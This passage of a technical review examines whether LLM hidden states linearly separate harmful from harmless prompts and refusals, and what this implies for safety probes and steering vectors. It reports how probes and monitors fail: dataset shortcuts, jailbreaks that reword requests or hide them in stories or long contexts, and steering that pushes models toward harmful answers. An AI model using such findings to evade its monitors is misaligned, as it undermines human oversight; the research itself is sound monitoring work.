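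A flat boundary can also exist at a much lower ratio, because the ratio counts spread in every dimension. Two normally distributed classes in 4,096 dimensions, with a within-class variance of 1 in each dimension and averages 6 units apart, have a ratio of 0.004, but the best hyperplane would misclassify only about one case in 700. A researcher can show that no hyperplane separates a set of points only by trying to fit one and failing, as Saglam and colleagues did with the small GPT-2 models.

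The clearest evidence for sense (d) comes from agents, models that can act through tools such as an email account or a bank's payment system. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models 400 harmful tasks, each after 0 to 20 ordinary ones. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent had performed or attempted the harmful action. All seven became safer as the conversation went on. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely in 6 percent of cases when the harmful task came first and in 58 percent when it followed 20 ordinary tasks.

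Sun and colleagues took the hidden state at the first generated token, reduced it to two dimensions with PCA, and fitted a straight line between safe and unsafe outcomes. The line classified more than 90 percent of cases correctly in every model they show. They report no held-out test, but a line in two dimensions has only three adjustable numbers and was fitted to up to 3,200 cases per model, so it has little room to overfit. All the requests are harmful, so the line can't be separating harmful requests from harmless ones, as in sense (a).

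The line also does more than detect the conversation's length. The published safety rates imply that someone who knew only the number of preceding tasks, and always guessed the more common outcome for that number, would be right 62 percent of the time for Qwen3 4B and 71 percent for Gemma 4 4B. But the same 400 tasks recur at every conversation length, so the line may partly separate tasks that the model nearly always refuses from tasks that it nearly always performs. Also, if the stored state belongs to the first token that the model wrote rather than the position before it, that token may reveal the outcome. Sun and colleagues don't make clear which position they used, and they don't name the layer.

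Outcomes are harder to define for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, because the reasoning and the answer can differ in safety. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, had automated judges rate the two separately on 313 harmful prompts. The ratings disagreed in 26 percent of cases for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and in none for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

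Zhou and colleagues also compared hidden states just before the reasoning begins with those just before the answer begins. Here they labelled prompts as harmful or benign, which is sense (a). For three models, they computed the average cosine similarity between the states of harmful and benign prompts at each layer. A lower value means the states point in more different directions. In the deeper layers, similarity was much lower before the answer than before the reasoning. They attribute this to training that rewards only the final answer. A simpler cause may also contribute. When the answer starts, the model can normally draw on its written reasoning, which may already include a statement that the request is harmful.

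High cosine similarity is also weak evidence that two classes are hard to separate. If every harmful state were (10, 1) and every benign one (10, −1), the similarity between the classes would be 0.98, but a horizontal line would still separate them. Zhou and colleagues' PCA plots show only weak separation before the reasoning, but such plots can leave out a direction that separates the classes. A linear probe at both points would test separability directly, but they don't report one in this analysis.

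Most of the reported scores are therefore for separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. None of these studies reports a held-out score for a linear probe that uses the final hidden state to predict whether a model will refuse or comply.

### The final layer or an earlier one

For prompts, several studies compare the last layer with the others:

| Study | Classes | Measure | Best layer | Last layer |
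|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saglam and colleagues | pairs of scientific fields, 11 models | accuracy on the fitted texts | the last in seven models, at most two layers earlier in the other four | best or close to it |
| Ermellino and colleagues | social media prompts, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC | 0.92 (layers 13 and 14 of 28) | 0.89 |
| Ermellino and colleagues | ToxiGen, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC | 0.83 (layer 13 of 28) | 0.81 |
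| Sim and Park | prompts from seven benchmarks, nine models | AUROC | 0.941 | 0.933 |

Across Ermellino and colleagues' four generative models and five datasets, the last layer's AUROC was 0 to 0.05 below the best layer's, and about 0.02 below on average. The gap was largest on social media prompts, where the best layers were between about halfway and two-thirds of the way up the model. An earlier layer therefore usually separates safe from unsafe prompts slightly better, but the final hidden state is nearly as good.

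The two studies point to very different layers partly because they measure different things. Saglam and colleagues found that scientific fields become more separable towards the final layers, as they expected, because the unembedding matrix acts linearly on the final state. Jennifer Xu's signal-to-noise ratio peaked in the middle layers, and she suggests that the model forms its intention to refuse or comply there. But irrelevant spread also lowers the ratio, so a probe might separate the replies just as well at layer 16 as at layer 9.

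Saglam and colleagues' explanation covers only distinctions that affect the next token. The model predicts that token from the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, so any distinction that changes it should be available there in a form that U can use. If a model starts its refusals with "I" and its other replies with "Sure", the explanation covers the difference between refusing and complying. It covers the harmfulness of a request only so far as harmfulness changes the reply. This suggests that the final layer should be relatively better at separating outcomes than prompts, but the studies above don't make that comparison.

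### How normalisation can create a boundary

The model normalises the last layer's output before applying U, and this step can itself make two classes linearly separable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a case, using true and false statements in a one-layer toy transformer. In the training text, true statements tend to occur together, so recognising a false one helps the model predict what comes next.

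A stripped-down version shows the mechanism. Suppose the toy model reads a country followed by a city. It recalls the country's capital and adds that city's vector to the hidden state, then subtracts the vector of the city it has just read. It also adds a constant vector c. All these vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. After a true statement, such as "France, Paris", the two city vectors cancel and the state is just c. After a false one they don't:

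"France, Rome": h = c + paris − rome

"Italy, Paris": h = c + rome − paris

No hyperplane can separate true from false here, because the midpoint between these two false states is c, the state of every true statement. A hyperplane with both false states on one side must have their midpoint on that side too.

RMSNorm divides each state by its length, up to a constant factor. A true state has length 1, so its component along c stays at 1. A false state has length √3, so its component along c shrinks from 1 to 1/√3, about 0.58. A threshold at 0.8 then separates every true statement from every false one, even though the toy model never stored truth along c. Before normalisation, every state had the same component along c, and the false states differed only in being longer.

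Normalisation can also make separable states inseparable. The states (1, 0) and (3, 0) lie on opposite sides of a vertical line at 2, but dividing each by its length moves both to (1, 0). Only boundaries through the origin are guaranteed to still separate the same states, because dividing a state by a positive number can't change the sign of w · h.

Nobody has shown that safety boundaries in real models arise as in the toy case, but the effect matters for any comparison between the last layer and the others. By default, the transformers library, which Saglam and colleagues used to run their models, returns the last layer's state after the final normalisation and the other layers' states before it. A jump in separability at the last layer could therefore come from that layer's computation or from the final normalisation's division by length.

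## Whether the boundary tracks wording, harmfulness or refusal

Researchers usually take their harmful prompts from one dataset and their harmless ones from another, so a probe that separates the two may only have learned to recognise the datasets. A common pair is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that uses only the final punctuation separates them with an AUROC above 0.99, which is better than most of the probes described so far. Llorente-Saguer removed the full stops before fitting anything, but other differences in wording are harder to notice.

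### Wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated which differences the probes use. They trained support vector machines on the last token's final hidden state, using one malicious and one benign dataset for each, and tested them on prompts chosen so that particular shortcuts would fail.

| Test prompts | Correct verdict | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
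| New prompts from the two training datasets | either | above 98% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | benign | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | malicious | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | malicious | 0–43% |
| Malicious prompts with the harmful content replaced | benign | 8–37% |
| The same harmless prompts, rephrased | benign | 83–100% |
| XSTest, safe part (harmless prompts with alarming words) | benign | 20–60% |

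The rows for Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench come from seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained these probes on Alpaca and one of two malicious datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They report accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points, but some drops on Dolly were as small as about 4 points.

These figures are hard to interpret because each new test set contains only one class. A probe with a good direction but a badly placed threshold could miss nearly all of HarmBench and still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench, which is a bad sign but doesn't rule out good ranking. For example, one probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 5.4 percent of Dolly and 0.4 percent of AdvBench, which is compatible with any AUROC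 from almost 0 to about 0.95.

Grammar is one plausible cause of the near-zero scores. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could do well by distinguishing questions from instructions, and it would then classify nearly all of AdvBench as benign.

In controlled tests, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of these prompts as malicious. Final full stops can't fully explain these errors, because HarmBench prompts don't have them and the probes did about as badly on the altered HarmBench prompts as on the altered AdvBench ones. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them correctly.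 Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on the phrasing typical of malicious datasets. The XSTest result points to vocabulary as a second cue, because the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

They also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short sequences of words and uses no hidden states. It reached 84 to 100 percent on new prompts from the training datasets, and usually more than 95. This shows that wording is enough to separate the datasets, but it doesn't show that the probes used wording.

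The rephrasing test is also imperfect, because text rewritten by GPT-4o may carry GPT-4o's style. Maruyama and Pace found signs of this in an exploratory LessWrong post that the forum's automated screening rejected. They tested 39 published copies of Olmo 3 7B, saved at different points in its training. On Wang and colleagues' prompts with the harmful content replaced, the mean difference separated harmful from harmless prompts little better than chance before training. On the rephrased prompts, separation improved again at early stages, which suggests that the rewriting had added a new cue.

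Their main experiment is useful because an untrained network has not yet learned any concept of harm. At each stage of training, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful prompts and Alpaca prompts at layer 15. Near the start, this difference already separated new prompts from the same sources with an AUROC of about 0.9. When they had a language model reword the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but it rose as training went on and was high again by the end. The model had therefore learned a distinction that doesn't depend on the exact words. That distinction could still be one of topic rather than harm, since a trained model represents "gun" and "firearm" similarly whether or not the request is dangerous.

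### More varied training prompts

Training a probe on one harmful dataset does little to make it learn anything more general than that dataset's features. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists 18 datasets used for detecting malicious prompts, many of which contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can get the label by recognising the dataset. A stricter test trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite a gap of 8 to 16 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) between this test and ordinary cross-validation. They add that the work they cite found no causal role for dataset-specific features in that gap. A probe can therefore fail on new data for other reasons, even when a shortcut is available.

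David and Fomin used the leave-one-out test to study a way to improve probes with little extra compute. After the user's message, they appended a short instruction telling the model to start its response with "Input is" and a class, malicious or benign. They read the hidden state at the last token of this instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the reply. For each of three open models, they trained linear probes on 12 of 13 benchmarks at a time and used them to rank the malicious prompts in the held-out benchmark against a shared pool of benign prompts.

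The instruction raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the scores were already high. It helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Appending an irrelevant fact about the ocean did not help on Llama. But asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, helped about as much as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". Asking the model to classify evidently matters more than telling it what to look for, though naming the real classes did help at very low false-alarm rates.

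The gain is small compared with the drops Wang and colleagues report, but the starting point was also much better. On HarmBench, which the probe had not seen, Llama's AUROC was 0.81 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama 3.1 8B flagged at most 29 percent of HarmBench. That rate depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a direction learned from a dozen datasets clearly carries over to unfamiliar prompts. David and Fomin don't claim that the direction measures real harmfulness, and they note that their instruction is itself a pattern of the kind Wang and colleagues warn about.

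A deployed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, provides similar evidence. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on its hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their training data included harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Their simplest probe, which computes w · h for every token and averages the results, wrongly flagged 11 percent of new harmless look-alikes and missed 14 percent of short attacks. This false-alarm rate is far below the 40 percent on XSTest. The two sets of prompts differ, but training on look-alikes probably explains much of the gap.

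The same probe, which Kramár and colleagues had trained only on short prompts, missed 99 percent of attacks in long ones. Their long prompts surround the harmful request with entire code repositories. The probe averages over all tokens, so a 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one part in 18,000, and almost any direction would fail. A linear probe that used the highest value of a running average instead missed under 2 percent of the long attacks, but it flagged 14 percent of harmless long prompts and 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe they chose weights the tokens within ten-token windows and keeps the highest-scoring window. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged about 1 percent of harmless long prompts.

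Much of the failure on new data came from how the probe combined tokens, so such a failure doesn't always mean that the boundary follows wording. The chosen probe still missed 42 percent of prompts in which another model had worked the attack into a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a better probe design and more varied training data.

### Harmfulness and refusal

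A probe that ignores wording could still be tracking either harmfulness (sense a) or the coming refusal (sense d). Telling these apart requires testing the probe on harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such prompts for three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked at two token positions. One is the last token of the user's instruction. The other is the last of the chat template's markers, from which the reply begins. At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful prompts and those of answered harmless prompts. They then gave every other prompt the score

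s(h) = cos(h, average refused harmful state) − cos(h, average answered harmless state)

which is positive if the prompt is more like the refused harmful ones. The two positions gave opposite results:

| Prompts | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the end of the template, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | refused harmful prompts | answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | answered harmless prompts | refused harmful prompts |

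At the end of the instruction, prompts group mainly by harmfulness. A few tokens later they group mainly by whether the model will refuse, although in Llama 2 this pattern appears only in later layers. The harmless prompts that the models refused come from XSTest, so many contain alarming words. At the end of the instruction they still group with the other harmless prompts, which is evidence that the grouping does not depend on wording alone. But these results are averages over groups, and individual prompts overlap.

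Zhao and colleagues also computed a mean difference at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and found an average cosine of about 0.1 between the two on Llama 2. The low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because two directions can be close to perpendicular without standing for two concepts. Llorente-Saguer kept the labels fixed at harmful and harmless and changed only how the prompt's hidden states became one vector, either by taking the last token of the template or by taking the highest value of each entry across the prompt's tokens. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, a cosine of roughly 0.3, yet each ranked prompts well even when applied to the other kind of vector, with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

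In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmless prompt normally gets "No". If the refusal direction made the model treat the prompt as harmful, adding it should change the answer to "Certainly". In Qwen2, adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer as "No", while adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly". The two directions therefore affect the answer differently, which cosines alone couldn't show. The refusal direction seems to make words of denial more likely, whatever they mean in context.

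A probe trained on refused and answered prompts will probably learn to detect the coming refusal, especially if it reads the end of the template. If someone rewords the request about tricking the grandmother so that the model complies, the probe is likely to classify it as "safe" because the model isn't going to refuse. A monitor needs to catch such prompts. Sim and Park's probes also read the last token of a templated prompt, so part of their AUROC may come from refusal. Training a probe to detect harmfulness requires both harmful and harmless prompts, with refused and answered examples of each, and labels that depend only on the request.

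Hidden states at the end of the instruction help detect harmfulness, but not reliably. Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness score as a detector and tested it on harmful prompts that the models had answered. It caught 94 percent of them for Llama 2 but only 59 percent for Llama 3 and 55 percent for Qwen2. Some jailbreaks that rewrite the request persuasively also lower the harmfulness score, so the model's states no longer mark the prompt as harmful at either position. Both Zhao and colleagues and Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts remain about as separable in models that no longer tend to refuse.

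### One direction or many

Fraud, hate speech and weapons have little in common as topics, so it isn't obvious that one hyperplane should work for all of them. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 55 categories of harm. For each category, the researchers trained a linear probe on ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca, using the output of the attention part at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the vectors' total length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

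(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ at 0.95, it was 1 in every layer but one. If the vectors are equally long, a typical probe is therefore about 13 degrees from a single shared direction.

The direction that the probes share may not be harm. Every probe has Alpaca prompts as its safe class, so their directions could be similar simply because they all point away from Alpaca. If three groups of prompts have averages equally far from one another, the lines from one average to the other two meet at 60 degrees, even if those two groups have nothing in common. Fifty-five directions at 60 degrees to one another would put 51 percent of the total in the first component. Shah and colleagues' figure of 95 percent is well above that, so their harmful prompts do share something that Alpaca lacks, but it could be the style of the dataset that all 55 categories come from. The probes averaged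 90 percent accuracy on new prompts from the same sources. Combined into one detector, they averaged only 65 percent at distinguishing HarmBench from school maths problems, which ought to be easy.

Maruyama and Pace reached a different answer by computing a direction for each of seven harm categories as a difference in means, using 1,000 prompts per category. The directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed close together throughout Olmo's training. The direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest, and the seven never merged into one. Much of this arrangement was already visible before training, so it partly reflects shared words. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. This would be expected if a model must recognise many kinds of request but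 refuses them all in much the same way.

Another way to count directions is to delete one and see whether a new probe can still separate the classes. Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's weight direction from the states, trained again, and still got high accuracy. Llorente-Saguer deleted the mean difference, and on four small chat models the average AUROC of a new direction fell to 0.60. (It was 0.78 when the states came from the end of the template.)

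These results are compatible because deleting the mean difference between the classes removes more than deleting a probe's direction does. Once the mean difference is gone, the two classes have the same average, so every linear score has the same mean in both. Deleting the probe's direction leaves any difference between the averages that lies along other directions. In the graph-paper example, the mean difference points straight up. Deleting it puts both the safe and the unsafe dots at 0, 2 and 4, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Deleting the best separating direction, (−1, 1), leaves the averages 2.1 apart and an AUROC of 0.67. Finding a second accurate probe after deleting the first one's direction therefore doesn't show that harmfulness has a second dimension in the model.

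Transfer is more informative than rank for a boundary that has to work on new prompts. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, without final punctuation, in each of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. On two harmful datasets it was not fitted to, the direction had a mean AUROC against Alpaca of 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. Against XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts, the means were 0.979 and 0.975. One direction can therefore cover several datasets of plainly worded English requests. David and Fomin's results suggest that this depends on the model. In Gemma 4, a direction fitted without one source of malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.74 on that source, and adding their classification instruction raised it to 0.93. Llama and Qwen reached 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction.

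### Separable prompts and unsafe replies

A model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and still comply with both. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared the base Llama 3 8B, which has no safety training, with two versions they trained, one to give stock refusals to harmful requests and the other to explain why a request is harmful and redirect the user. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged 92.5 percent of the base model's replies to AdvBench unsafe, compared with 44.6 percent for the version trained on stock refusals and 35.6 percent for the one trained on explanations.

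The hidden states of the prompts showed no such difference. Zhang and colleagues took the last token's state before the reply for 300 AdvBench and 300 Alpaca prompts, and tested linear probes on these states by cross-validation. In all three versions, the probes were about 99.7 percent accurate at an early, a middle and the final layer, or roughly two mistakes in 600.

AdvBench and Alpaca prompts can be distinguished by a full stop, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their probe may be using the source, topic or phrasing. Their result therefore doesn't establish that the base model recognises harm and complies anyway. Llorente-Saguer's comparison is better controlled because it strips the punctuation. In each of four model families, the AUROC for the base model, the chat model and a version with refusal removed differed by at most 0.013. Prompts are therefore about as separable in a model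 without safety training as in a chat model, although it remains unclear what mixture of topic, phrasing and harm the direction tracks.

Safety training can still change the direction. In three of the four families, the base and chat models' directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and the base model's direction worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma 3 they were 73 degrees apart. At a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, the base model's direction detected 18 percent of harmful prompts in the chat model, while the chat model's own detected 75 percent.

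Behaviour can differ this much even when separability is equal because the gap between harmful and harmless prompts affects the first word only to the extent that it aligns with the rows of U, as in the earlier case of "I" and "Sure". Safety training may turn part of that gap towards directions that favour "I", which need not change a probe's accuracy on the prompts.

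## What separability in the final hidden state guarantees for steering

A steering vector, like the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, can affect the next word only through U. The effect is easiest to calculate when a researcher adds the vector directly to the state that U multiplies.

### The same push in every context

When the researcher replaces h with h + av, the logits become

U(h + av) = Uh + aUv

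The added term aUv doesn't contain h, so every context gets the same change to its logits, whatever the prompt is and however far the reply has got. Write s(t) = uₜ · v for the push that v gives token t. After the softmax, the odds between tokens i and j are

p′(i) / p′(j) = [p(i) / p(j)] × exp(a(s(i) − s(j)))

If steering raises the logit of "I" by 2 more than the logit of "Sure", it multiplies the odds of "I" over "Sure" by e², about 7.4, for both the request to trick the grandmother and a request for a cake recipe. Suppose the odds of "Sure" over "I" are 3 to 1 for the scam and 1,000 to 1 for the recipe. Steering lowers them to 0.41 to 1 and 135 to 1, so the model now usually refuses the scam and still provides the recipe.

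This looks selective only because the model already had different odds for the two requests. If a model without safety training favoured "Sure" equally on both, no fixed vector added at this point could make it refuse one and answer the other. This holds even if a hyperplane perfectly separates the two prompts' hidden states, because aUv doesn't depend on which side h is on. To use that boundary, a method has to make the added vector depend on h.

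Increasing the steering strength a can make a favoured token less likely. As a increases, the logarithm of p(t) changes at the rate s(t) − s̄, where s̄ is the average push over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with larger pushes, so s̄ rises, and a token becomes less likely once s̄ exceeds its push. For example, suppose "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" start at 75, 24 and 1 percent and get pushes of 0, 1 and 2. The probability of "I" rises to 58 percent at a = 2 and falls to 14 percent at a = 5, when "Sorry" has 86 percent.

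Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that mean-difference steering has this effect in a simplified model, where each concept is a set of tokens and the model has learned the training probabilities exactly. The probabilities of tokens in the target concept peak at higher steering strengths than those of other tokens. Only tokens with the largest push keep becoming more likely as strength increases, and only those with the smallest push keep becoming less likely. They report that experiments on eleven language models support these predictions.

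In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half of the gap in mathematics accuracy between the base model and a fully trained one. When they multiplied it by U, the token with the highest score was "To". The vector was active at every position, but it had its largest effects on the first token of the reply. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent token was "Step", and adding it to the prompt worked even better than the vector when the model always chose the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector stays active after the first token.

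### Normalisation and earlier layers

Researchers usually add the vector before the final normalisation. Write r(h) for the scale by which RMSNorm divides a state h. The logits after steering are then

U(h + av) / r(h + av) = [r(h) / r(h + av)] × (old logits) + [a / r(h + av)] × Uv

Both factors depend on h, so the change now varies with context. The same vector has less effect on a long state than on a short one. If steering lengthens the state, it also shrinks all the original logits, which makes the model's choice of token more random.

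Increasing a also has a limited effect. As a grows, the first factor approaches zero and the logits approach Uv / r(v), which is the same for every prompt. Suppose that normalisation gives every state a length of 5, and that the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" is the state's second coordinate. If a researcher starts from (5, 0) and adds 5 units to the second coordinate, the state becomes (5, 5), which normalisation shrinks to about (3.5, 3.5). Adding 50 units instead gives about (0.5, 4.98) after normalisation. The logit difference can never exceed 5, so the odds of "I" against "Sure" can never exceed about 148 to 1. At 50 units, the first coordinate, which stands for everything else the model computed about the prompt, has also shrunk by nine tenths.

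The remaining layers also transform a steering vector added at an earlier layer. The resulting change in the state that U multiplies is δ. Sinii and colleagues measured this kind of change in the hidden states after the last layer. The average changes caused by vectors trained at different earlier layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector. The changes also varied from token to token, although they clustered around a common direction. Multiplying U by an early-layer vector is therefore a poor way to predict which tokens the vector will promote.

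### From a margin between tokens to a bound on behaviour

Wolf and colleagues avoid this problem by stating their guarantee in terms of δ, regardless of how δ arises. Their theorem, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025, concerns a single token. They class every possible next token as good or bad and define the behaviour score B as the total probability of the good tokens minus that of the bad ones, so B ranges from −1 to +1.

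The theorem has two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that the length of δ is proportional to the steering strength, ‖δ‖ = λa, as long as a isn't too large. Assumption 2 is about separability in sense (c), the rows of U. With e = δ/‖δ‖ for the direction of the change, it requires

e · (u_g − u_b) > D for every good token g and every bad token b

This requires the change that steering causes to point in a direction that separates the good and bad rows with margin D. That is a stronger condition than the existence of some hyperplane between them.

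The bound follows in a few steps. Let R be the odds of a bad token against a good one, meaning the total probability of the bad tokens divided by that of the good tokens. Steering multiplies each token's exponentiated logit by exp(uₜ · δ). By Assumption 2, even the bad token with the largest factor falls behind the good token with the smallest factor, by at least exp(D‖δ‖). The new odds R′ therefore satisfy

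R′ < R × exp(−D‖δ‖)

The score is B = (1 − R)/(1 + R), which equals tanh(−½ ln R). Substituting the bound on R′ gives

B′ > tanh(D‖δ‖/2 + arctanh B)

Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 against a good token, so that R = 3 and B = −0.5. If D‖δ‖ = 2, the new odds are at most 3e⁻² = 0.41, and the score is at least (1 − 0.41)/(1 + 0.41) = 0.42. Under a strong jailbreak, with odds of 200 to 1, the score starts at −0.99, and the same push guarantees only −0.93. Guaranteeing a score of zero would take D‖δ‖ = 5.3.

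The formula in the paper's main text lacks the factor ½. For the 3-to-1 example it would promise a score of 0.90. This can't be right, because with one good token and one bad token whose gap is barely more than D, the score is only just above 0.42. The proof in the appendix does end with the ½, and Wolf and colleagues never reconcile the two formulas. The main text would be correct if D were the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest token, which is half the gap and a common definition of the margin for support vector machines. But Assumption 2 defines D as the whole gap. The mistake carries over into a corollary about how much steering a given score requires, which asks for only half the necessary strength. (An earlier version of the proof also had the largest and smallest factors the wrong way round, which the revision corrects.)

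According to the same corollary, enough steering can defeat any adversarial prompt. Without normalisation, this follows from the assumptions, because the bound approaches +1 as ‖δ‖ grows. With RMSNorm, if the learned weights are treated as part of U, every state that U multiplies has the same length, so ‖δ‖ can't exceed twice that length. This limit may be too high to matter in practice, but steering could fail against a prompt that favours unsafe outputs strongly enough.

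The theorem also assumes that every token is either good or bad. If a vector raised "I" above "Sure" and raised some meaningless token above both, it would satisfy the inequality for every good-bad pair and still produce gibberish. Wolf and colleagues prove another version in which neutral tokens score zero. In that version, δ has to separate the good tokens from all the others, which is much harder in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If good, bad and neutral tokens start with 20, 60 and 20 percent of the probability, D‖δ‖ = 2 guarantees a score of 0.39.

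### Does real steering satisfy the assumption?

Wolf and colleagues checked Assumption 2 with 40 good and 40 bad tokens in Llama 2 13B. By Cover's result, some hyperplane will almost always separate 80 points in 5,120 dimensions, however they are labeled. If the 80 tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix are linearly independent, a researcher can also solve for a vector that adds any chosen amount to each token's logit. The guarantee is therefore easy to obtain when the researcher can freely choose the change to the final hidden state, but it amounts to adding numbers to the logits of a list of tokens.

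The change in the final hidden state, δ, must separate good tokens from bad ones. This is demanding because the researcher adds vectors at earlier layers and doesn't choose δ directly. A random direction would put all 40 good tokens above all 40 bad ones with a probability of about 1 in 10²³. If δ separated them this way for real prompts, that would be strong evidence that steering vectors derived from texts carry over to answer tokens.

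The check is much weaker than that. For each version of the model, Wolf and colleagues used three harmful instructions from AdvBench. For each instruction, they plotted the distance between the centres of the good and bad tokens against the coefficient, and over some range it grew at least linearly. But this distance measures the mean gap, and Assumption 2 requires the smallest gap to be positive. As with the graph-paper dots, the smallest gap can be negative even when the mean gap is large.

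The choice of tokens is also partly circular. The two lists were the model's top 40 tokens with steering on and its top 40 with steering off, chosen on the assumption that the model is aligned in one case and not in the other. A token usually enters the steered list because steering raised its logit, so steering would tend to raise that list's logits relative to the unsteered list's even if the vector were random. A better test would fix both lists in advance, for instance by labelling the replies that each token leads to, and report the smallest gap.

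The paper gives two estimates of the slope Dλ, the amount by which the gap grows per unit of steering coefficient. The distances measured in the appendix give 0.1 to 0.3, while fitting the theorem's curve to the model's behaviour gives 0.5 to 3. The first range is lower even though it should overestimate D, because the distances are mean gaps and D is the smallest gap. The mismatch is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but it suggests that steering's actual effect is far above that minimum.

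The fitted slopes may also reflect differences among the instructions rather than the margin. In the experiments on harmful instructions, the model always chose its most probable token, so the score for each instruction jumps from one extreme to the other at some coefficient. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 instructions and explain that the average changes smoothly because different instructions flip at different coefficients. The curve's steepness then depends on how much those coefficients vary across instructions.

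The first version of the paper included a more direct test. It steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards bias, asked whether it agreed with ten racist statements, and computed a score comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The score followed a tanh-like curve as the steering coefficient changed. With only two tokens, though, this score always equals the tanh of half the logit difference, so the shape mainly confirms that the difference grew roughly in proportion to the coefficient.

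These problems concern the explanation. The steering itself had large effects, pushing chat models towards harmful or racist answers and base models towards refusing harmful instructions.

### Misplaced tokens

Wolf and colleagues also prove a version for an imperfect classifier, where some bad tokens are on the wrong side. Let m be the starting probability of these tokens divided by that of the good ones, and let M be a limit on how far any of them lies beyond a good token in the direction e. The bound becomes

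B′ > tanh(D‖δ‖/2 + arctanh B) − 2m exp(M‖δ‖)

The probability of the misplaced tokens relative to the good ones grows exponentially with steering strength. The table below shows the guaranteed score for starting odds of 3 to 1 against a good token, with m = 1/10,000 and M = D.

| D‖δ‖ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens on the correct side | −0.50 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
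| Some bad tokens misplaced | −0.50 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.40 | no guarantee |

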